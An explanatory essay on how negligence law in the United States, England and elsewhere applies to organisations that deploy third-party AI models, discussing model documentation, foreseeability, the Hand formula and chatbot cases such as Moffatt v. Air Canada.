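# What an organisation must understand about an AI model before deploying it

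## Deployers, model documentation and the law of negligence

Most organisations that use general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, did not build them. Banks, hospitals, insurers and public bodies pay another company for access to a model and use it in their own services. If the service then harms someone, that person may sue for negligence, the part of the law that makes people pay for damage they cause through carelessness. A court will ask what the organisation understood about the model, or should have found out, before deploying it.

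In February 2026 the American insurer Travelers launched AI Claim Assistant, a voice service for customers who call to report car damage. OpenAI (2026), whose models run the service, reports that the assistant answers questions about the customer's policy, gathers the details and submits the claim. Travelers connected the models to its claims systems and expanded the service from eight states to the whole country within two months. Of the customers who use it, 85–90% now complete their filing through it. According to the trade publication Carrier Management (2026), callers can ask for a live specialist at any point, and the assistant can also help them decide whether to file a claim. Travelers said that it chose OpenAI after "extensive testing and benchmarking", but did not say what it had tested.

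Here OpenAI is the provider, the organisation that builds a model or system and supplies it to others (American writers often say "developer"). Travelers is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers or the public. EU law has its own definitions of both words. One firm can be both. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Builds Insurance-Specific LLM* (2026) reported in July that Travelers' engineers had developed their own language model.

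Other firms often stand between the deployer and the model's provider. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets rules for users of its Claude models, extends to customers who reach Claude through cloud companies and authorised resellers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require prior approval for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for companies that only build a model into their own application. A clinic that buys a chatbot from a software vendor, which gets the model from a cloud company, may have no contract with the model's provider and may have to ask which model the chatbot uses.

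### What providers publish about their models

Most of the documentation a deployer can read about a model reports the results of evaluations, which are structured tests made up of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. The model card was an early attempt to give such results to the people who needed them. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, complained that people who wanted to use a trained model in a particular setting had no way to understand its effects before deploying it. They proposed a one- or two-page record with nine sections, covering among other things the model's intended uses, the data behind it, its measured performance for different groups of people, and its known limits. One entry, inspired by warning labels on food and toys, was to list uses outside the model's scope. Their example was a notice that a model is not for texts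 under 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model does a single job, so its makers can measure how often it is wrong, and for whom, and can think of most of the ways a buyer might misuse it.

Providers of large language models now publish system cards, which are long reports released with major models that describe their evaluations, risks and safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review posted on LessWrong in June 2026, gives the length of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models as 319 pages. Anthropic corrected the document two days after its release because some figures had the wrong model's name and the text gave the wrong setting for the model's best score on one test. Readers also have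 to work out which product a card covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models that OpenAI's paying and free users talk to, whereas Travelers built its assistant on the Realtime API, a separate OpenAI product for companies that make voice applications.

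Even 319 pages cannot document a language model as completely as two pages documented the smile detector. OpenAI's *GPT-4o Model Card*, which covers an older model, states that its scope is narrower than the range of abilities people could draw out of the model. It excludes custom fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) and refers readers to the cards for two earlier models as well. Language models are hard to document fully because their uses are so general. A model behind an insurer's claims line has to respond to whatever the caller says, in combination with the insurer's instructions, policy wording and database results. OpenAI cannot test the model on a policy it has never seen, or list every business that will want to use the model. Some facts about how the model will behave on the claims line therefore remain undocumented until the insurer carries out local validation,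 which means testing the model on the insurer's own data, users and tasks.

### The elements of negligence and the role of foreseeability

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that the claimant must show all this to be more likely than not, and that the details vary by American state. His essay is mostly about the engineers who build AI systems, but he adds that the same theory would put users at fault for carelessly using systems that others trained. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, also write about the builders and leave other firms in the supply chain to later work. Applying their points to deployers is an inference, but a fairly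 safe one, because the duty they describe binds everybody.

Foreseeability means whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. It matters to three of the elements:

- **Duty.** Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a duty of reasonable care that a company owes to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. An insurer's callers plainly belong to that group.
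- **Breach.** A defendant breaches the duty when it falls below the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable person or organisation in its position. The more likely and the more serious the harm looked beforehand, the more caution a court will expect.
- **Causation.** The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and also that the carelessness was its "proximate" cause, which rules out harm too remote or too surprising to lay at the defendant's door.

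Arguing that nobody could have predicted a chatbot's exact words does little to help a defendant on proximate cause. Choi explains that the precise manner of the injury is unimportant if its general nature was foreseeable, and he gives little weight to the argument that an AI model is an independent actor whose conduct breaks the chain of causation. An insurer that knows language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently has therefore foreseen enough to meet this test. The outcome is less certain in marginal cases, however. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and observe that judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair. Scholars also disagree about how well the concept suits AI.

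For some claimants, the requirement to show damage is a bigger obstacle than the novelty of the technology. Negligence law deals mainly with injury to people and property, and a caller whom the assistant wrongly talks out of a valid claim has lost only money. Choi notes that courts often dismiss suits over purely financial loss and leave the parties to their contract, although a minority allow recovery where they can limit its scope. A hospital whose model suggests the wrong dose does not have this protection if the patient is physically injured.

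### Constructive knowledge and common practice

Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, the law treats a person as knowing what reasonable inquiry would have revealed. A deployer that never opened the system card may therefore be treated as knowing about a fault described there, even if it truthfully says it did not know. The standard is objective. Choi writes that a person who builds models could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, though nobody would expect him to know cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. By the same reasoning, an insurer should know what a careful insurer would have learned about its model, but is not liable for a weakness that specialists discovered last week.

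The best-known authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held two tugs liable for the loss of two barges. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. The weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast a warning the evening before, but neither tug received it. The only radios on board belonged to the masters personally and did not work, and the owner of the tugs had neither supplied radios nor checked the masters' sets. The owner could point out that only one towing line equipped its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand replied that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence but "never its measure", since a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt a new and available device, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

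People usually cite the case for that point about custom, but for a deployer the nature of the missing device is at least as important. A radio is a means of finding out about danger, not of making a tug stronger, and the court held the tugs answerable for what they would have heard. The court also found evidence that the warning would have changed the voyage. Four other tows had taken shelter that morning because of a milder forecast, and the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have put in had he heard the evening one. A claimant against an insurer would likewise have to show that a careful reading of the system card, or a competent local test, would have led the insurer to act differently, so failure to read a warning that was too vague to act on would not be enough.

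The barges were also unseaworthy, with leaks and failed pumps, and their owner was liable too, but this did not release the tugs from liability. Similarly, a provider that supplies a faulty model and a deployer that fails to inquire about it can both be liable.

The decision has limits as a precedent for AI. Arlington's forecast was about one storm on one night, and a good radio was cheap and reliable, while a system card describes general tendencies and takes days to read and understand. The court also had no settled practice to override. Hand found that there was no custom at all, since some tugs had radios and some did not, although *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes going without one as the common practice of the time. A settled practice does carry weight. In *Scott-Paine v. Motortanker V. L. Keegan II* (1964), the same court called a tanker's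 customary way of approaching a dock "highly relevant", though it accepted that the custom did not prove due care.

Choi would go further for AI developers. Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their own profession rather than by what the court considers reasonable, and he suggests that this approach may suit AI development, where practices are still changing and experts disagree. If judges extended it to deployers, an insurer that had not read a model's system card could defend itself by showing that other insurers do not read them either. Nothing in the tugboat case supports that defence, and an insurer would have trouble showing that using a chatbot makes it a member of a profession like medicine or law.

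### The Hand formula

Fifteen years later Hand tried to state how much care is enough. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke from her moorings in New York Harbor, and a tanker's propeller holed her. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours and nobody on board noticed the leak. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the court made her owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting the precaution if

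B < P × L.

Judge Learned Hand offered his formula as an aid to thought and ruled only that a barge in a crowded wartime harbour should have an attendant aboard during working hours of daylight, unless the attendant has an excuse for being away. The probability that a barge will break loose (P) rises when a storm threatens or when other barges are constantly moving about. Likewise, a language model may need little checking when clerks use it to search old files but a good deal when it responds to the public.

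Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer is about to put a model behind its claims line. Reading the provider's documents and testing the model on the insurer's own policies and recorded calls would cost $40,000. Without that work there is a 3% chance of a $5 million loss, and with it the chance is 1%. Since the precaution does not remove the risk altogether, the right comparison is between its cost and the part of the expected loss that it averts:

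(3% − 1%) × $5,000,000 = $100,000.

The work costs $40,000 and saves $100,000 on average, so a reasonable insurer would do it. The cost would equal the average saving if the work reduced the chance of harm by 0.8 percentage points, because 0.8% of $5 million is $40,000. The formula also limits the duty. An outside audit that cost a further $60,000 and cut the chance from 1% to 0.5% would avert only $25,000 of expected loss, so the insurer could decline it without being negligent.

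L includes other people's losses as well as the insurer's own costs, and the insurer can estimate it from its own records. According to OpenAI, Travelers handled more than 1.5 million claims last year and paid more than $23 billion, or roughly $15,000 a claim. At that average, about 330 abandoned claims would come to $5 million. Car damage usually costs less, so it would take more claims to reach that total, but a single model answers all the calls and can repeat the same misreading of a policy to every caller it affects.

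P is much harder to estimate. Suppose the insurer has read nothing and can say only that checking would lower the chance of the loss by between 0.2 and 4 percentage points. The expected saving is then between $10,000 and $200,000, and the formula gives no answer. The insurer could still have been careless even though it did not know whether the precaution was worth its price, because the precaution consists largely of finding that out.

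To see this, suppose the 3% in the example is an average of two possibilities. There is a one-in-four chance that the model has a serious fault on this insurer's calls, such as inventing exclusions, in which case the risk of the $5 million loss is 9%. Otherwise the risk is 1%. The insurer can find out by testing whether the fault is there, and if it is, can stop the assistant from answering questions about coverage, which brings the risk down to 1%. The test therefore averts $400,000 of expected loss one time in four, an average of the same $100,000 (less the cost of the repair). This makes the test worth paying for even though it finds nothing three times in four. A court that applies the idea of constructive knowledge will use the P that a reasonable insurer would have arrived at after looking, regardless of the defendant's own guess.

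An insurer would need some idea of the risk to know how much to spend on measuring it. In practice, measurement can start with inexpensive steps. Reading the relevant parts of a system card takes a few days and helps to decide whether testing is worthwhile and what to test. Even sensible testing can miss a rare fault. If 300 trial calls produce no errors, an error rate of up to about 1% is still consistent with the result at the usual 95% level of confidence, which could mean 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 real calls. If a deployer tested sensibly and more testing would have cost more than it saved, the deployer is not liable in negligence for the missed fault, and the loss stays with whoever suffered it.

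### The legal weight of voluntary standards

Few judges or jurors would know without help how an insurer ought to examine a language model, so they are likely to look for a published standard. The main American candidate is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard issued in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Kierans and colleagues argue that such standards already have legal force, because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and a standard helps to show what that is. An expert witness for the claimant might point out that the framework advises testing systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, and that the insurer has no record of doing so.

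Breaking a standard hurts a defendant more than following it helps. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts generally treat failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, whereas even compliance with binding regulations is typically necessary but not sufficient to escape liability. Choi agrees that compliance would be persuasive but not conclusive, but he doubts that the NIST framework is definite enough to be of much use. It consists largely of broad principles such as fairness and explainability, it leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment, and NIST acknowledges in it that experts do not agree on how to measure these things. A deployer can satisfy most of this with paperwork alone. The advice to test before deployment is harder to satisfy that way, and so is more useful to a claimant.

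The provider's conditions of use may be a more precise standard, because they deal with particular trades. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in insurance without human review. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any recommendation that determines the outcome of an insurance claim, and requires the customer to tell the claimant that AI was involved. Where the law permits, it waives the review, but only if the decision is to pay the claim in full. A policyholder is not a party to these terms. But they are short, public and written for this use, so an insurer that let a model refuse claims on its own would find it hard to argue in court that nobody had foreseen the danger.

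## The English legal statement of 2026 and the dispute over foreseeability

English courts use much the same elements of negligence as American ones, but they have decided very few cases about AI. The fullest guide to how they might decide such cases is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs it. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce's job includes promoting the use of English law for new technology. The taskforce therefore had some stake in the statement's main conclusion that English law can already deal with AI.

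Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, wrote *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* with advice from eight other experts. The statement deals only with unintentional harm. It also leaves out data protection and issues arising from public authorities' use of AI, as Whittaker, one of the eight experts, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* A council that relies on a model to decide who receives a benefit will therefore find less help in the statement than a bank or a law firm will.

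The statement does not bind any court, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes the taskforce's warning that it "is not intended to be legal advice". But judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), only weeks after the taskforce published its reasoning that bitcoin is property, a High Court judge accepted it. Whether bitcoin is property is a yes-or-no question, but negligence depends on the facts, so a judge who agreed with the whole statement on AI would still have to decide what a particular hospital ought to have done.

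*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article about American law, describes a case that can be used to test these ideas. A hospital uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. Suppose that the hospital belongs to an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals in England, and that the trust bought the agent from a software company, which had built it on another firm's general-purpose model. Suppose too that the agent moved the patient because it relied on an old letter describing her as stable and missed a newer test result.

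### Who owes the patient a duty

The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between the firms in such a supply chain. An NHS patient has no contract with any of them, so her family must sue in negligence and show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. This is easy to show against the trust. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist, who owes patients a duty whether she reads their scans with or without AI, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains.

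The software company's position is less certain. The taskforce thinks that the developer of a narrow tool for reading scans may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. An agent that ranks a long waiting list could fit that description, because nothing on the list shows that a patient has been ranked wrongly.

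On this point the taskforce cites a Canadian case, *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), as Mandagere notes in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026). The Supreme Court of Canada held the maker of a breast implant liable because it had not adequately warned surgeons that the implant could rupture. A maker that does warn the surgeon properly can discharge its duty to the patient, and the surgeon is then responsible for acting on the warning. If English courts treated AI in the same way, a model card that was candid about the model's limitations would protect the provider from liability, while a deployer that had not read it would be exposed.

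The firm that built the general-purpose model is the least likely defendant. The taskforce considers it unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of its model. Such a model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to prove that the provider should have foreseen the one at issue. But Mandagere explains that a provider may owe a duty where foreseeable harm follows from a foreseeable use, and points to *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. Because chatbots are made for conversation, OpenAI would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable. A provider would also find it hard to argue that it could not foresee its model's use in an industry for which it has written rules, as OpenAI and Anthropic have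 both done for insurance.

The words "insufficiently tested" in the taskforce's view are important for deployers. If nobody tested the model on hospital waiting lists, its provider can cite that as a reason it owes the patient nothing. The loss is then likely to fall on the firms that used the model for this purpose without testing it. A&O Shearman call these firms the "squeezed middle", because they may be liable to the people below them in the chain but unable to recover from the provider above. A deployer that wants the provider to share the risk must negotiate this in the contract, and a small clinic will have little bargaining power.

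Documentation also matters when the deployer itself loses money and sues its supplier. English courts can reduce a claimant's damages if the claimant was partly to blame, which is known as contributory negligence. The taskforce gives the example of a user who fails to follow the instructions and warnings supplied with an AI system.

### What counts as carelessness

An English professional is generally not negligent if a responsible body of the same profession would have acted in the same way. Lawyers call this the *Bolam* test, after a 1957 case. The House of Lords later added in *Bolitho* that the professional opinion must withstand logical analysis. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co expects the test to remain central when doctors use AI. If doctors commonly used AI tools without learning their limits, that practice would therefore protect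 them only if the judge found it logically defensible.

The taskforce says a professional's use of AI could fall short if they choose a model that does not suit the task, do not understand the system well enough, or fail to carry out due diligence, which matters most when the system is new or comes from an untested provider. Clyde & Co add that someone who does not understand a tool will have trouble showing that they used it with reasonable care. Someone must test whether the system suits the task before relying on it, and someone must keep checking its output. Telling a client about the AI does not excuse a failure to do these things.

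In the cardiac case, a court might ask whether the trust had found out what the agent does when two documents disagree. It might also ask whether the trust had run the agent on last year's waiting list and compared the result with the order its cardiologists chose, and whether a doctor had to approve any decision to move an urgent patient down the list. A trust that did all this has a good answer to the charge of carelessness, even though the patient died.

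The taskforce wrote its list for professionals such as doctors, lawyers and auditors. The same failures would probably count against a retailer's purchasing department, because most of them are failures to find out about a danger before exposing other people to it.

A professional can also be negligent for *not* using AI. The taskforce's examples are a radiologist who does not use a reasonably priced system that is highly effective at finding tumours, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a very large volume of similar transactions, and a solicitor who fails to suggest an AI tool for reviewing a mass of documents. A&O Shearman object that professionals should use their own judgment to choose between adequate tools, and they read the radiologist example as limiting liability to cases where the tool would have made a major difference. A hospital cannot tell whether a tool would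 make a major difference without evaluating it, so refusing to look at such tools at all carries a legal risk, though a small one until most comparable hospitals use them.

### When reasonable care is not enough

An organisation remains responsible for a non-delegable duty even if it carefully chose somebody else to do the work. The taskforce added a discussion of these duties after consulting on a draft, and gave the example of an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool from another company. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare it has taken responsibility for providing. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable for harm from a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe.

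The order in which a hospital treats heart patients depends on how ill they are, so a court could well regard scheduling as part of their care, even though it looks more administrative than diagnosis does.

It is less clear whether the patient's family could win if nobody had been careless. *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a girl who suffered a brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court treated a non-delegable duty as a duty to see that whoever does the work takes care. If that reasoning applies to software, the trust answers for the software company's carelessness but does not guarantee that the agent will work. The family would still have to show that the company should have done something differently, and the company could reply that no reasonable programmer would have predicted the error. Mandagere reports that a negligence claim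 may fail on that ground.

A trust that pays the family can ask a court to make the software company contribute, under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The court divides the loss according to each party's responsibility for it, so what the trust knew also matters here. If the company had warned in its instructions that the agent handled old letters badly and the trust had ignored the warning, the trust could expect to recover less. Clyde & Co advise hospitals buying the tool to secure an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover such losses.

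Most deployers owe their customers no duty of this kind. Employers do owe their staff one, to provide a safe system of work, so a warehouse company whose scheduling agent sends workers into the path of a forklift would be in a similar position to the trust. If a customer sues an insurer or a bank for negligence, the result will usually depend on whether the firm took reasonable care, and therefore on what it should have foreseen.

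### Foreseeing the kind of harm or its exact path

The taskforce thinks it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). It is difficult to decide how broadly to define "kind". For example, an agent managing a waiting list might delay an urgent patient because it relied on an old letter instead of the previous day's test result. Anyone who gives software this job can foresee that it may delay an urgent patient, but hardly anyone would predict that cause. The family's lawyers will argue that the kind of act was delaying a patient, while the defendant's lawyers will argue that it was relying on an old letter over a newer test result.

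English courts have often preferred the broader description when someone suffers physical injury. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, a boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were foreseeable, although the explosion was not. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council failed to remove a rotten boat from its land, and the boat fell on one of two boys who had jacked it up to repair it. The council was liable because it should have foreseen that children would meddle with the boat and hurt themselves, even if it could not have guessed how. On this approach, the family does not need to show that anyone expected the letter to be misread, because the misreading is like the explosion in *Hughes*.

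The cases do not all support the same conclusion. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of hot liquid and caused an eruption that burned a worker. A splash would have been foreseeable, but the Court of Appeal rejected his claim because nobody then knew that the cover could react with the liquid in that way. A hospital could argue that the agent's error was more like the eruption than the splash. This argument would be stronger for a type of failure that nobody had yet observed in language models than for one that their providers already describe.

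American law is more complicated, because courts describe the foreseeable harm differently for duty, breach and proximate cause. Abungu reports that most state courts look at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk when deciding whether there was a duty, while a few consider only general categories, and courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from that question. For breach, most courts do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable, so two equally drunk drivers are equally negligent even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. A claim can still fail on proximate cause if the chain of events was unexpected. The story about the letter would therefore help an American hospital more on duty and proximate cause than on breach.

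Andrew Selbst made the case for deployers in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), which deals with people who use AI tools to help them make decisions. They often use a tool because it can find patterns they cannot see, so they may be unable to tell when it is wrong. Knowing that 2% of its answers are wrong does not help a doctor identify which ones. Abungu reports that Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland take a similar view of AI more generally, arguing that neither operators nor developers can know which precautions would be enough.

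In the cardiac case, Selbst's argument is a good defence for a booking clerk who sees only a ranked list of names, but a weaker one for the trust, which decided how to test the agent and who would review its decisions. The trust could know that the agent would delay some patients, even if it could not predict which ones, and a cardiologist who read the file would have noticed the new test result. Selbst's argument has more force where no person can check the answer, for example if a tool finds signs of disease in a scan that looks normal to every radiologist.

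Other scholars think that foreseeing the category of harm should be enough. According to Abungu's summary, Maarten Herbosch argues in *Liability of AI Agents* (2025) that a court can still find negligence if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category. Because the argument covers users, it applies directly to deployers. Gabriel Weil takes a similar position on proximate cause, but writes about developers.

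A calculation with invented figures supports them. Suppose there are fifty unusual ways the agent could misread a patient's file, each affecting one urgent patient in 10,000. A hospital could not be expected to predict any particular one. But if no patient is affected by more than one, together they affect 0.5% of urgent patients, or about ten a year in a hospital that treats 2,000. The probability in the Hand formula covers all the harm a precaution would prevent. Requiring a doctor to approve every downgrade guards against all fifty errors, and the hospital can adopt this rule without knowing what they are.

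If courts judged foreseeability by a category as broad as "AI error", the requirement would never protect any defendant, because everybody knows that AI systems make mistakes. A category like "delay to an urgent patient" avoids this problem because it is narrow enough for a hospital to work out what it should do about the risk. Even when such a delay is foreseeable, a hospital that has taken reasonable precautions can still win.

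### Arguments about providers, applied to deployers

Abungu would make it easier to sue developers when autonomous agents injure people. Many legal scholars treat the opacity of AI models as inherent and say it makes the models' errors hard to foresee. Abungu replies that developers chose this opacity when they could have used more transparent methods, such as simple decision trees, but preferred complex neural networks because these are more accurate and can do more. In Abungu's view, a firm that accepted unpredictability in exchange for performance should not escape liability on the ground that its product was unpredictable. Abungu therefore argues that American judges deciding whether a developer owed a duty should accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. Juries would still examine the details of the case when considering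 breach and proximate cause.

The argument does not apply directly to a hospital, because the hospital did not choose how the model works. It did choose to give the waiting list to an agent instead of ordinary scheduling software with fixed rules, and it decided whether the agent could change the list without a doctor's approval. In both decisions it may have given up some predictability for convenience. Performance also affects safety, though. If the agent delays fewer urgent patients than the old software did, choosing it may have been the careful decision, and Abungu's reasoning would be unfair to the hospital and perhaps to the developer.

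Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor look at the whole supply chain in *Locating Fault for AI Harms* (2025). They draw on systems theory, an approach to safety that attributes accidents to poor control over a system of people, organisations and machines, and not just to one broken part. Under this approach, a court would ask what each firm could have foreseen and controlled. The model's provider could have measured how often the model relies on outdated text in a long file. The software company could have made the agent ask for help when two documents disagreed. Only the trust knew that its files were full of old letters. This reasoning extends easily to deployers, since they are part of the system, and it makes them most responsible for the facts that only they can know.

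Even if everyone agrees the harm was foreseeable, the family still has to prove what the defendant did wrong, and AI companies hold most of the evidence and expertise. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for claims against developers. A plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could then find in her favour but would not have to. One test of a malfunction would be whether the model had violated a clear expectation of safety. Moving a critical heart patient down a waiting list would probably meet that test.

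The proposal is harder to apply to the hospital. It builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself. One version requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this version is of little use against developers, and it would not fit the hospital well either, because the hospital shares control of the agent with its suppliers. Under the other version, the court asks whether such accidents ordinarily result from the negligence of a class of people that includes the defendant. An operation might be wrongly delayed because the agent was badly built or because the hospital failed to test it, so the delay alone does not show that the hospital was careless. The family would need further evidence against the hospital, for example that a trial on real patient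 files would have revealed the fault.

Ramakrishnan also worries that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating their models' risks. Deployers have a similar reason not to test, because a test that reveals a fault becomes evidence against a hospital that deploys the model anyway. The doctrine of constructive knowledge reduces the advantage of not testing, but the family would still have to show what a test would have found.

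In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence benevolently, and the defendant's critically, when the defendant's breach of duty has made the facts hard to prove. A seaman's widow had claimed that noise at work damaged his hearing, but his employer had never measured the noise on its ships. The taskforce suggests that courts may take the same approach to AI, for example when a professional ought to have recorded a decision about whether an output was reliable. If a trust should have tested its scheduling agent but did not, it would be in a weak position to insist that the family prove what the test would have shown.

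## Air Canada and New York City: errors by public chatbots

Wrong answers from a company's chatbot usually cost people money rather than injuring them. In negligence cases, courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, but they make an exception for some people who reasonably rely on a careless statement. Lawyers call this negligent misrepresentation, and it was the basis of the best-known ruling on a chatbot, a small-claims decision about two plane tickets.

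### The bereavement fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about these fares, and it replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date. The reply linked to another page of the website, which gave the airline's actual policy of not accepting requests after the journey.

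Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay the refund.

Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also relied on its standard contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. Rivers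 awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

### What the tribunal asked about care

Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. On negligence, Rivers said that a company must take reasonable care to make sure its statements are accurate, and found in one sentence that Air Canada had not done so. He then explained why customers should not have to check one part of a website against another, which supports the finding that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable but has little to do with what the airline did before the chatbot went online.

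Rivers did not ask who had built the chatbot, what its supplier had said about its accuracy, or whether anybody had tested it with questions about refunds. The airline told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI.

Rivers wrote that it makes no difference whether information comes from a static page or a chatbot. This is persuasive about who is responsible, but less so about whether the company took reasonable care. A misstated refund policy on a web page is good evidence of carelessness, because somebody wrote it and nobody corrected it. A language model can misstate the policy even when every document the company gave it is correct. An airline that had tested its chatbot on 500 refund questions before launch, and had received 500 correct answers, could plausibly say it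 had taken reasonable care. Rivers did not have to consider such a defence because Air Canada offered no evidence of any checks. In theory the customer must prove carelessness, but if the deployer has no record of testing, proving that the chatbot gave a wrong answer may be enough.

### Later rulings

No court has to follow *Moffatt*. The tribunal's procedure is meant to be quick and informal, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Rivers also added up the two fares incorrectly, which cost Moffatt $10. In an email to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law scholar Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem superficially. The Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine doubted that small claims courts would set the rules on AI and corporate liability.

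A German court has since examined the question of care more closely. Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. In April 2025 somebody asked it whether the company's two managing directors, doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment, although neither man had completed any specialist training.

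The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the May 2026 judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the company could not have foreseen the error, because a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts, which contained no false claims about the two doctors. The court held that under German unfair competition law the chatbot's answers were the company's own conduct. Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could control what it was allowed to say, so the company was liable whether or not it could have foreseen the error.

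The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if foreseeability had mattered. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so the company should have expected the question. The company or its contractor should also have realised that the chatbot might hallucinate (make up) the answer. Preventing this before launch would have been easy. On this reasoning, a deployer must know what its customers are likely to ask and that a model can invent an answer even when its source documents are correct. It can learn both without reading a system card. The court did not decide whether a company is also responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions.

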